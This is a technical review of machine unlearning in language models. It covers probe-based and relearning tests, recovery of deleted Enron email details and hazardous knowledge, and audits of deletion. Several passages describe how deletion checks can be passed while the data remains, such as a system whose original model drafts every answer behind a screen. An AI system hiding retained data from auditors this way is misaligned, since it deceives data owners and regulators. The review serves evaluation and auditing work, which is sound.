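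The figures also depend on how the model samples. They come from unrestricted sampling, which can pick even very unlikely tokens. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability. With that share at 20 per cent, leakage on TOFU barely rose as the number of sampled answers grew.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also tried to remove the leaks by sampling the model repeatedly during unlearning and adding every leaked answer to the forget set. Their method, RULE (unrelated to the refusal method of the same name), reduced leak@64 on TOFU to 0.029, far below the retrained model's score. A model with a score that low has learned to avoid the right answer, even where a model never trained on it would sometimes guess it.

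### PARS: training against the best available probe

The remedy in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* is Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). Training minimises

L_f + α L_r − β L_p

L_f is the NPO loss on the forget set and L_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set. L_p is the average loss, over four chosen layers, of probes trained to predict the forgotten text as accurately as possible from the hidden states. A low L_p means that probes can recover the text from the hidden states. Because L_p has a minus sign, training pushes it up, and the model learns hidden states from which even a good probe can't recover the text. With Llama-2-7B the four layers were 24, 26, 28 and 30. PARS added about two hours to the training time and increased memory use by 15 to 50 per cent.

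TOFU scores are the percentage of answers that imply the correct one. "After relearning" means after a short round of further training on part of the forget set.

| TOFU | Forget set | leak@64 | After relearning | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 30.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 34.7 |

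PARS has the lowest forget-set score and does no harm on the retain set. But its advantage over NPO disappears after relearning, when both score 20.4, and its leak@64 is still 73.7. The retrained model in the 2025 experiments scored 56.5. This comparison is rough, since NPO scored 69.2 there and 75.9 here, but if it holds, PARS covered only a little over a third of the distance from the original model to the retrained one. The introduction to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports "perfect" forgetting and an 82.7 per cent cut in leak@64, neither of which matches these figures. RMU's score of 96.7 is also strange, because it is worse than the original model's.

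PARS does better on MUSE-News, where "articles" means continuing an article from its opening and "questions" means the short-answer questions.

| MUSE-News | Articles | Questions | leak@64 | Articles, relearned | Questions, relearned | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 | – | – | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.5 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 38.7 | 88.7 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 40.7 |
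| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 26.8 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

Before relearning, PARS is no better than the others on articles or questions. After 75 steps of further training, the other three methods in the table score around 40 on reciting the articles, while PARS scores 26.8. That is 35 per cent below SAM, which is designed to resist relearning, and PARS is 10 per cent below SAM on the questions. The paper reports reductions of 61 and 19 per cent, which its own table doesn't support. This is the best evidence for PARS, because relearning is an attack it did not train against. Song and colleagues' penalty on their own audit score had the opposite effect. PARS trains its probes on the forgotten text and keeps updating them, so fooling one fixed measurement isn't enough, which may be why it did better.

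PARS also held up slightly better against prompts with an added string of characters optimised to draw out the answer. On TOFU, its overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.198, compared with 0.219 for NPO. On MUSE-News, it was 0.093, compared with 0.096 for SAM, a negligible difference.

In a membership test that compares a text's least likely tokens with the rest of the vocabulary, PARS scored −104.6 on the TOFU forget set, while the original model scored −1.8 and the other unlearning methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3. The researchers count a lower score as better forgetting, but a score this extreme probably means that the model gives the forgotten answers almost no probability, which would help an outsider identify them, as with SCRUB's inverted scores. This is probably a side effect of the probe loss having no upper limit. Gradient ascent had the same problem, and PARS moves it inside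 the network.

A model trained against one kind of probe may also still be readable by another. Rupa and Andy penalised a model for any separation between memorised and reworded texts along the direction their probe used. A new probe of the same kind then got every held-out text wrong at the deepest layer. Reversing its answers would have classified every text correctly, so the information was still there, though an auditor might have recorded complete erasure. Rupa and Andy had applied the penalty only at the last token, and a probe that averaged over all positions scored up to 0.979. When they penalised the average as well, a simple probe fell to 0.548 at one middle layer, but a more flexible one still scored 0.789. PARS's probes are linear decoders at four layers, and nobody has tried other kinds of probe on the resulting model.

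### What this means for DareU

The researchers did not probe DareU or any other method based on reinforcement learning. The most similar method they tested is NPO, which also works on the probabilities of the model's output. DareU's attribution score depends only on the text of the answer, so in the toy example a model that always answers "2004" would get the same score whether or not b still held the right year. Reinforcement learning changes the layers below the decoder, so DareU may well disturb what those layers store, but only as a side effect.

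Sampling is a separate problem because a correct answer that has become fairly unlikely would hardly affect the average ROUGE-L score that Lu and colleagues report, but would raise leak@64.

Lu and colleagues already had the three models needed for a proper test on TOFU: the original Llama-2, the DareU version and the retrained one. Someone could train the same probes on all three, holding out whole authors so that the probes can't learn about them, and run leak@64 on each. If DareU only suppresses the biographies, its probe scores should stay close to the original model's while its answers look like the retrained model's. If it erases them, its probe scores and answers should both be close to the retrained model's.

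## Recovering forgotten content by further training

Relearning trains the unlearned model itself, whereas probing trains something new on top of the model and leaves it unchanged. Anyone with the weights can attempt relearning, and so can customers of a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. It can also happen by accident, when a developer continues training an unlearned model on new material. If the new training could have taught the forgotten content, its quick return does not show that the model had it all along.

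### Recovery and teaching

The simplest relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set itself. Lu and colleagues ran this test on DareU, and *BLADE* (2026) reports that the forgetting produced by its own unlearning method also weakens under the test. The test has a flaw, because any model gets better at a text by training on it, including one that has never seen it.

The number of training steps needed to recover a secret does not by itself show whether the secret had been removed. Rupa and Andy edited a secret sentence out of a small network, then recovered it with a single step of training on that sentence. The unedited network took two steps, so by this measure the network that still had the secret appears to have forgotten more. They conclude that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. They are probably right, but their step counts don't include a network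 that never learned the secret, which might also need only a few steps.

A better test is to split the forget set, train the model on one part, and ask only about facts in the other that can't be worked out from the first. Any answers the model recovers must then have been in it already.

Suppose a model has learned the birth years of 100 invented people, and a developer unlearns all of them. A tester trains the model on the birth years of 80 of these people and asks it four-option questions about the other 20. The tester then does the same with the original model and with a control model that never learned any of the birth years.

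| Model | Correct before the extra training (%) | Correct after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 95 |
| Unlearned | 30 | 80 |
| Never trained on the birth years | 25 | 30 |

The control gained five points because the extra training taught it the question format and perhaps which years were common. The share of the knowledge that the unlearned model still had is therefore

(80 − 30) / (95 − 30) = 0.77

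If the 100 people came from a few large families, the control might learn enough from siblings to reach 60 per cent. The unlearned model's score of 80 per cent would then mean it had kept (80 − 60) / (95 − 60), or 57 per cent, of the forgotten content. If the tester trained the models on all 100 people, every model would score about 95 per cent, and the scores would not show how much the unlearned model had kept.

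### How the held-out test began

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, were among the first to keep the relearning text separate from the test questions. They used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then fine-tuned it on some of the forgotten questions and answers, leaving out everything that mentioned one chosen book by each author. Asked for famous books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After relearning, it gave the correct title, *Le Petit Sultan*, which was not in the relearning text. Relearning recovered the omitted titles more than 70 per cent of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning.

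In another experiment, Hu and colleagues used public information to recover dangerous biology and computer-security knowledge that models had unlearned. They fine-tuned the models on general paragraphs that a GPT model wrote with the help of public articles, none of which answered the test questions. A language model then graded the models' answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO lowered the score to between 1 and 1.67, and this fine-tuning raised it back to between 5.08 and 5.2 for all three methods.

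They also ran a toy experiment to test when relearning works. They trained Llama-2-7B on strings of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, made it forget the strings, and retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the original data contained the pair seven times, the model recovered "Mark" in every test after 17 steps. With three repetitions it did so in 23 per cent of tests, and with one it never did. A model may therefore pass a relearning test and still contain a fact that has only weak links to the retraining text.

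Four months later, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) turned the idea into a general test. Under its definition of removal, a model that has properly unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 should end up with the same weights, apart from chance variation, as it would have if the organization had been founded in 1949. In information theory, this means that the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.

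Nobody can directly compute how much knowledge a large model keeps after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They used gradient difference, RMU or training on random wrong answers to make Llama 3 8B unlearn three collections of facts from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, exam questions and the WMDP questions on dangerous knowledge. They then retrained the model on 628 of the questions and tested it on 157 others. It reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived. Stronger unlearning did not help. On the 20th-century dates, retraining recovered most of the accuracy even when RMU had badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

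The results differed when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random names with random birth years and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. A model that had never learned these facts reached 31.2 per cent at best after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100, a recovery rate of about 31 per cent would mean nothing was left, so the other two methods seem to have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they advise researchers to test unlearning on facts from pretraining as well.

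To check that the test detects hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model that was certain to have some. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining on some of these birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83 per cent. But the researchers expect that training on some facts might not recover the rest if each fact is hidden in a different place.

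The choice of retraining text also affects how much is recovered. On TOFU, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with a similar sentence structure to the forgotten text revived it better than text on the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, same-topic text recovered nothing, while similarly structured text brought back the forgotten keywords within a few updates. Testing with only same-topic text would have missed that the model still had the facts.

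*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's design to whole concepts, using retraining paragraphs that leave out the answers. Adding SAM, a training technique meant to make forgetting harder to reverse, to two unlearning methods changed accuracy after relearning by only about one point. SAM may have had little effect because both methods alter a small part of the network.

### Neurons that hide an answer

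Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside the network for the reason why forgotten content returns. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to a given answer:

influence = activation × gradient

A neuron's influence on an answer is its activation (its current value) times its gradient (how much the answer's probability would change per unit of extra activation). A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 has an influence of +0.6. An unlearning method could erase the fact by reducing that influence to +0.1. It could also leave the neuron alone and train a second one to an influence of −0.5. The total is +0.1 either way, but with two neurons, anything that weakens the second brings the answer back. Yang and colleagues call neurons like the second one spurious unlearning neurons.

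One study tested whether unlearning weakens neurons' positive influence on the forgotten answers or strengthens their negative influence. It recorded each neuron's strongest positive and strongest negative influence before and after unlearning facts about celebrities in the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. For most methods, the negative influence grew by much more than the positive influence fell. With gradient difference, the positive influence fell only in the last layers.

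The gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change in activation, and it shrinks when the answer is already very unlikely. The influence scores are therefore a rough guide to where a fact is stored, and the retraining results matter more.

Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference. At each training step, it penalises any change in the influence of neurons that already have a negative influence on the forgotten answers. The method can then make an answer unlikely by weakening the neurons that support it, but less easily by strengthening those that oppose it.

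To test this, they retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set and measured accuracy on the rest. In a separate test, they retrained each one on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers unrelated to the forgotten facts. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2. The TOFU scores are ROUGE-L recall times 100, and the original model scored 90.4.

| Method | Celebrities, after a tenth of the forget set | Celebrities, after Alpaca | TOFU, unlearned | TOFU, after a tenth of the forget set | TOFU, after Alpaca |
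|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 48.7 | 23.4 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 |
| Preference optimization | 31.6 | 15.3 | 19.6 | 87.4 | 26.6 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | – | – | – |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 31.8 | 21.1 |

The celebrity questions have three options, and Yang and colleagues tested only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. Every method therefore started at zero, and a model with no knowledge that guessed afresh would get about 33 per cent right. Gradient ascent's 68.4 per cent is good evidence that the facts had survived, but scores below 33 are not evidence of recovery, and none of the Alpaca results on this model is clearly higher than that. The percentages also seem to come from only about 20 questions (68.42 per cent is 13 out of 19), so SSIUU's lead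 over NPO may be a single question. SSIUU did better on a second model, Qwen-2.5, where it scored 4.8 per cent and NPO scored 23.3.

The TOFU results for RMU and preference optimization are the most striking. The forget set had 40 questions about two invented authors. Both models returned almost to the original score after further training on a tenth of the set, though those four answers could hardly have taught them the other 36.

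It is harder to say how much SSIUU erased, because Yang and colleagues did not report a retrained model. In the DareU experiments, a retrained Llama-2 scored 38 on a larger set of forgotten TOFU authors, though it had not been trained on them. If the figure is similar here, SSIUU's 31.8 is what one would expect from a model with none of the forgotten content left, and part of the rise from 19.3 to 45.4 under gradient difference is a return to ordinary guessing. Unlearning had first pushed all of these models well below that level.

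### Private details in the Enron emails

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) included a retrained model in *PrivUn*. They fine-tuned a Llama-3.2 model on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. They tested 19 variants of unlearning methods for removing personal details such as email addresses. They gave each method only a fifth or a half of the details, because a developer could rarely find all of them.

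They asked the model for each detail in three ways: with a direct question, with some examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning it on 50 examples. The table shows the percentage of details the model gave when the methods had access to a fifth of them. The last column shows the model's score on questions about the news.

| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | News questions |
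|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 | 27.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 23.8 |
| Preference optimization | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 8.4 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 26.7 |

Fine-tuning quadrupled the number of details that even the original model gave out, so the comparison should start from 60.6. NPO covered only 8 per cent of the distance from there to the retrained model, although it looked nearly perfect on direct questions. RMU covered 89 per cent but ruined the answers about the news. The comparison is a little unfair to gradient ascent and RMU, which had ten passes through the 50 examples, while the original and retrained models had three.

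The retrained model is essential for interpreting these figures. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the older GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning extracted 46.7 per cent of the details from the original model and 42.1 per cent from the retrained one. The retrained model had never seen the emails, so it had presumably learned how Enron formed its addresses and inferred the rest from people's names. Even a recovery rate of 40 per cent is therefore almost no evidence that GPT-2 Large retained information from the emails.

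The researchers do not say where the 50 examples came from. This hardly matters for Enron, where the percentages imply about 4,100 details, but it matters a lot for their test on the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU authors, where the unlearned part had only about 84 questions. After fine-tuning, the model unlearned with gradient ascent correctly answered 26.2 per cent of those questions but only 8.8 per cent of the others, which had not been unlearned. One would expect such a gap if most of the 50 examples came from the 84 questions and the fine-tuning taught the answers.

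On the Enron data, unlearning a fifth of the details also suppressed the rest, and fine-tuning brought both groups back at almost the same rate. One of the other details was more likely to be suppressed if its gradient was similar in direction to those of the unlearned details (correlation 0.73 for gradient ascent). Whether the people involved had emailed each other made no difference. The methods may have made the model less likely to give out any address, in which case fine-tuning on fifty examples that give out addresses would reverse the effect for everyone.

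Chen and colleagues also compared the hidden states of the original and unlearned models layer by layer to see how deep into the network the changes went. They used a similarity score that is 1 when the states match. With NPO, the score stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28, but with RMU it fell to 0.83 at layer 20.

They therefore tried pulling the hidden states from layer 20 onwards towards those of the base model, which had not learned the emails. After further fine-tuning, 34.1 per cent of the unlearned details came back, and the answers about the news were as good as before. This improves on NPO but closes only 56 per cent of the gap to the retrained model. The method also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the data, which developers have for data learned in fine-tuning but not for facts learned in pretraining.

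### Scoring by how long relearning takes

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, make slow relearning the goal of unlearning. They train the unlearned model on the forget set and add up how far its error is from the final value at each step:

delay = Σₜ (E(t) − E*)

E(t) is the error on the forget set after t steps, and E* is the error of a model fully trained on that set. A higher total is meant to indicate that less of the data's influence remains.

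The sum includes the starting error, so it can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose E* is 0.1. A model with hidden knowledge starts at an error of 1.0, then drops to 0.3 and 0.1, so its delay is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. A model that never saw the data starts at 0.5 because it guesses some answers correctly, then drops to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its delay is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0. The first model gets the better score, although it reached E* in two steps and the second took four.

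Tran and Woo prove that under gradient descent the delay is at most the excess loss on the forget set multiplied by the condition number, which measures how much more steeply the loss curves in some directions than in others. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, with a single valley, which is not true of neural networks. Their method is meant to increase both quantities. It uses gradient ascent to raise the loss, and at every step it shrinks the weights slightly and adds random noise to raise the condition number.

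Tran and Woo tested it on image classifiers and on the image generator Stable Diffusion, but not on language models. The classifiers stayed close to retrained ones and relearned slowly. On Stable Diffusion, adding noise to an existing method reduced the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but the relearning delay also fell, from 538 to 524. Adding gradient ascent as well reduced the delay to 517. The models that produced less of the forbidden content relearned it faster, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Tran and Woo suggest that the Adam optimizer, which they used instead of plain gradient descent, may be responsible. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, so the same could happen with those models.

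A model that relearns more slowly than the retrained model has not forgotten more, and it may just be hard to train. Deeb and Roger tested a method designed to obstruct fine-tuning and recovered the knowledge by trying more training settings.

### Reading DareU's relearning curve

When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned DareU and the retrained model on the full forget set, DareU's recall rose faster. The two models started with nearly the same recall, so learning from the fine-tuning data does not fully explain the difference, and DareU probably retained some of the deleted biographies. Suppressing neurons would produce this result, but so would ordinary incomplete unlearning. Nobody has measured the influence of individual neurons in a DareU model.

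DareU relearned more slowly than the models trained with gradient ascent or "I don't know" answers, but those models could gain a lot of recall just by no longer producing gibberish or refusals, whether or not they remembered the authors. The work on suppressing neurons explains why such models recover quickly, but it does not show that DareU leaves less knowledge hidden.

DareU may well make shallow changes, because it rewards only what the model writes and its distillation term holds the rest of the model's behaviour in place. On the scientific abstracts, where the model had to forget one subject category, it could satisfy the reward with a general habit of changing the subject. A few abstracts from that category might then be enough to undo the habit, much as 50 examples did with the Enron details. Lu and colleagues ran their relearning test only on TOFU, where a single habit would have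 worked less well because the model had to tell the 20 forgotten authors from 180 others.

A held-out version would train the original, DareU and retrained models on 16 of the forgotten authors and test them on the other four. The result would matter to a firm that keeps fine-tuning an unlearned model on new clients' files. Those files may follow the same template as the deleted ones, and similarly structured text revived forgotten TOFU answers most easily.

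DareU might well pass a test of recovery by further training, because it trains the model to replace the deleted answers with wrong ones. When Deeb and Roger used the closest equivalent, training on random wrong answers, further training recovered almost none of the fine-tuned birthdays. But it recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy on facts from pretraining.

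## How an outsider could check that data is gone

Further training and probes both need the model's weights, which the person who asked for deletion almost never has. That person can usually only query the finished product. An independent auditor might get the weights, and a regulator can also demand the developer's records.

### A data owner who can only ask questions

A data owner can ask about the deleted material in several wordings and repeat each question many times to catch answers the model gives only rarely. An owner who watermarked the text before training can also look for the watermark in the answers, as WaterDrum does. If the service reveals the probability the model assigns to a text, the owner can also run a membership test.

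If a service passes all of these checks, it doesn't readily give the data out, which may be enough for someone worried about a phone number. But passing is weak evidence about what remains in the model, because the developer controls everything the owner sees. In experiments on image classifiers, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, passed output-based checks about 97 per cent of the time without changing the models' internal representations.

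Ordinary membership tests can also make unlearning look more effective than it is. A model that generalises well is confident about both the deleted texts and similar texts it never saw, so the test may barely separate them even before unlearning. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this "false memory" in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* and built an audit, U-LiRA+, to avoid it.

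Their solution is to plant examples that a model could get right only by training on them. In a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, such an example would be "I love this movie so much!" with the label "negative". The auditor mislabels a set of texts, puts a random half of them into the training data, trains the model and then unlearns that half. For each text, the auditor also trains two groups of small comparison models. One group learns the text and unlearns it, and the other never sees it. The auditor fits a bell curve to each group's scores and asks which curve better explains the audited model's score o:

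p = N_unlearned(o) / ( N_unlearned(o) + N_unseen(o) )

Suppose models that unlearned the text score 3 on average, models that never saw it score 0 on average, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the audited model scores 2, p is 0.82, and the auditor concludes that the text was probably in the training data.

Du and colleagues tried this on two small language models, with 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to guess a commenter's age group or income from a comment. They counted how many deleted texts the audit could identify while wrongly flagging fewer than one unseen text in a thousand. In one experiment with gradient ascent, an older audit found 21 per cent of the texts before unlearning and 1.6 per cent afterwards, but U-LiRA+ still found 17 per cent afterwards. Du and colleagues also report that over 70 per cent of unlearned texts remain detectable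 at this error rate, presumably in the worst settings. Retraining passed the audit, while the four approximate methods (gradient ascent, KL minimisation, NPO and the task-vector method) generally did not.

This is good evidence against the four methods, but a data owner cannot use U-LiRA+ to check whether a particular deletion worked, because the auditor has to plant mislabelled texts before training and then train and unlearn many comparison models. These texts are also the hardest case by design, so a method that fails on them may still remove ordinary texts fairly well. Du and colleagues tested only classification models because membership inference is poorly defined for models that write text, so the audit would need adapting before anyone could use it on DareU.

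An owner who recorded the old model's scores can also compare them with the new model's. Du and colleagues measured a model's confidence in a text before and after an update, and guessed that a text with a large change had been deleted. The attack worked even when the developer had retrained the model. In a test with 64 texts, it identified about 27 with a single mistake after retraining, more than after any of the approximate unlearning methods. Perfect deletion can therefore reveal what someone asked to delete, if outsiders can query both versions.

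Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose using the same signal as a receipt. They argue that a provider owes the user evidence of deletion. The provider, who holds both models, computes the gap

G = average over the answer's tokens of [ log p_original(token) − log p_unlearned(token) ]

If the original model gave each token a probability of 90 per cent and the unlearned one gives it 9 per cent, G is about 2.3. The evidence of deletion is how well G separates the deleted texts from the retained ones. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU and scored each on this evidence, forgetting, retention and secrecy about what was deleted. None did well on all four. Gradient ascent did not provide the evidence, probably because it also made the retained answers improbable.

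Their remedy shows that such a receipt may prove little. For methods that leave too small a gap, they train the unlearned model until the deleted answers have a G of at least 6, which makes each token about 400 times less probable on average. There is no reason to expect a gap that large in a model retrained without the data. They then hide the gap from outsiders by having the original model draft every answer. The system rejects any draft whose G is too high, bans the words it contained and generates another. Average scores for forgetting and retention rose from about 0.75 to about 0.90, but the unlearned model now only screens answers written by the original model, which still contains the deleted data. A data owner who questioned the system would see excellent forgetting, and the provider's receipt would appear to confirm it.

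### An auditor with the weights

An auditor who has the weights can run probes, sample thousands of answers and try relearning on part of the forget set. All of these tests need a retrained model for comparison, and outside small experiments no such model exists, because the developer chose unlearning to avoid retraining. Even if the developer trained one, the auditor would have to trust the developer's account of what was in its training data.

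In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the need for a retrained model. Their test needs only the unlearned model and a set of questions, with no probe training or attack. They represent ignorance with TOFU's invented authors, whom no ordinary model can know.

The model first reads a question about the subject together with its correct answer. The test takes the hidden states at one layer and averages them over all the tokens, which gives a single vector, h(q). It does the same for an anonymised copy with different names, in which Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden and Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. For question i with K anonymised copies, the difference is

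Δᵢ = h(qᵢ) − (1/K) Σₖ h(aᵢₖ)

The main experiments use one copy (K = 1). Subtraction should cancel what the two texts share, such as grammar, and leave what the model associates with the real names. The differences from many questions should point in roughly the same direction if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

To measure the scatter, Peleg and colleagues split the questions into ten groups and find the average direction of the differences in each. Their main score is the average squared distance between these directions, which works out as

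scatter = 2 − 2c

where c is the average cosine between two directions. Groups that all point the same way have a cosine of 1 and a scatter of 0. Unrelated directions have a cosine near 0 and a scatter near 2.

In all ten models tested, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the scatter was lower for 96 questions about the Harry Potter novels than for 100 TOFU questions. The average gap across the ten models was 1.20 with the layer chosen to separate the two sets best, and about half that at a single shared layer. The table gives the shared-layer results for six of the models.

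| Model | Harry Potter questions answered correctly (%) | Scatter, Harry Potter | Scatter, invented authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 4 | 0.22 | 1.32 |
| Gemma-7B | 8 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13 | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31 | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 1.12 | 1.15 |

The direction is consistent, but it is doubtful that the score measures knowledge. Gemma-2B answered the fewest questions correctly but has the tightest cluster, while Qwen2.5-14B answered the most but barely separates Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors. The comparison is also confounded by the choice of questions. All the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, so the same few names change in the same way. The 100 TOFU questions, drawn at random, must cover dozens of authors, each with a different name and a different replacement, so some of the extra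 scatter would appear even in a model that knew all of them. Comparing a model fine-tuned on TOFU with one that wasn't, on the same questions, would remove this confound. The size of the effect is unstable too. The gap is about 19 standard deviations in the main results, but 0.74 and not statistically significant in a later check with nine models and the same ten groups.

### Why scatter cannot serve as a certificate

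Peleg and colleagues then asked whether the test predicts how easily forgotten knowledge comes back. They applied five methods (gradient ascent, NPO with and without a retain-set penalty, a preference method and RMU) to three models, to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. They attacked the results in four ways, including these three:

- **In-context examples:** five solved questions about the subject go into the prompt before the real one.
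- **Optimised strings:** the attacker searches for 20 tokens that, added to the question, make the model give the answer.
- **Steering:** the attacker adds the difference between the real and anonymised questions to the model's hidden state as it starts its answer.

Across about 45 unlearned models, the scatter had a rank correlation of −0.51 with recovery through in-context examples, so the examples tended to recover less from models with more scattered differences. This correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. It was the only one that stayed both stable and significant when the researchers left out one model at a time. But the examples recovered almost nothing on average, so the correlation describes small differences in an attack that mostly failed.

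The sign reverses for the other two attacks. Peleg and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when the vectors spread over more directions. Higher entropy went with more recovery by optimised strings (correlation +0.45) and by steering (+0.48). They suggest that in-context examples rely on the model's own way of producing an answer, which needs one coherent direction, so scattering that direction blocks them. An attacker who searches or alters the hidden states directly may instead benefit from having more directions to exploit. They acknowledge that this explanation is a guess from the correlations. The sign also varied for optimised strings, since a related entropy measure at layer 30 had a correlation of −0.83 with recovery, based on only 11 models.

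This is a serious problem for using the score as a certificate, which needs a pass mark and an agreed direction. If more scatter counts as better, a developer could pass by scrambling the hidden states, leaving the model easier to attack by other means. If less scatter counts as better, the original model passes. The score can still be useful as a warning. After gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, the model reproduced none of the Harry Potter answers, but the scatter barely changed, which suggests that the model had only stopped giving the answers.

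### The risks of handing over the evidence

Some audits, including the one Zhou and colleagues propose, need the original model as well as the unlearned one. Testing the original establishes that the target data was there before unlearning, as Xu and colleagues point out in their survey. But anyone with both sets of weights may be able to reconstruct the deleted text. Du and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 texts and unlearned one text. They then searched for a text whose unlearning would move the weights in the same direction. Depending on the unlearning method, they recovered 66 to 82 per cent of the words with one model and 15 to 47 per cent with another. The attacker has to know which method the developer used, and an auditor normally would.

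DareU raises a similar problem. An auditor would need its classifier to confirm that attribution scores fell, but anyone with a copy could feed it a document and guess from the score whether that document was in the training data, and whose it was. Lu and colleagues therefore want developers to protect the classifier. Deleting it after unlearning would remove this risk, but an auditor could then check the result only by training another classifier with the deleted data.

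### What a regulator could require

A regulator can order a developer to produce documents that data owners would never see. Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence a regulator might collect. A mathematical proof of unlearning covers only the algorithm and the conditions that the proof assumes. A propagation audit checks whether the developer dealt with copies of the data and anything derived from it. For DareU, these would include the forget set, the original weights, the classifier and any model fine-tuned from the original. The audit would also expose a service that still used the original model to answer.

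Some checks have to be in place before training starts. *TrustErase* (2026) proposes a protocol in which a central authority trains the model, distributes secret "passports", and later verifies that the provider has applied the right one. Its intended uses include regulatory audits. The protocol could suit a hospital network that is about to train a model, but not a company that trained its model two years ago.

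The law sets no technical standard for erasure. Article 17 of the GDPR obliges an organisation to erase personal data without undue delay on any of six grounds, for example if it no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. Five exceptions cover freedom of expression, certain legal duties and public tasks, public health, research and archiving, and legal claims. In the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 data-protection authorities report on how 764 organisations handle erasure requests. Some organisations only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which the board concluded does not count as deletion. In its advice on back-ups, the board recommends that organisations verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Its guidelines on anonymisation, which could affect when a model falls outside the law, were still in preparation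 in February 2026.

France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, holds in its draft *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) that people's rights extend to any model that is not anonymous. A developer who still has the training data should consider retraining unless that would be disproportionate, which depends mainly on how sensitive the data is and what harm its disclosure could do. The developer can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once, but the GDPR allows at most three months to answer a request. The CNIL also recommends querying the model with carefully chosen questions to find out what it has memorised about a person. If the developer cannot rule out memorisation, it should tell the person so.

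When retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL's final advice from 2025 requires the developer to put robust filters on the system's output instead, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. These should preferably be general rules against producing personal data, not just a list of blocked names. *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* likewise lists only retraining and filters as methods for answering requests, not unlearning. In its 2024 draft, the CNIL described unlearning as a field with promising advances but judged that, in general, developers could not yet identify which weights correspond to a particular person. As of early December 2026, no data-protection authority appears to have accepted unlearning as compliance with Article 17.

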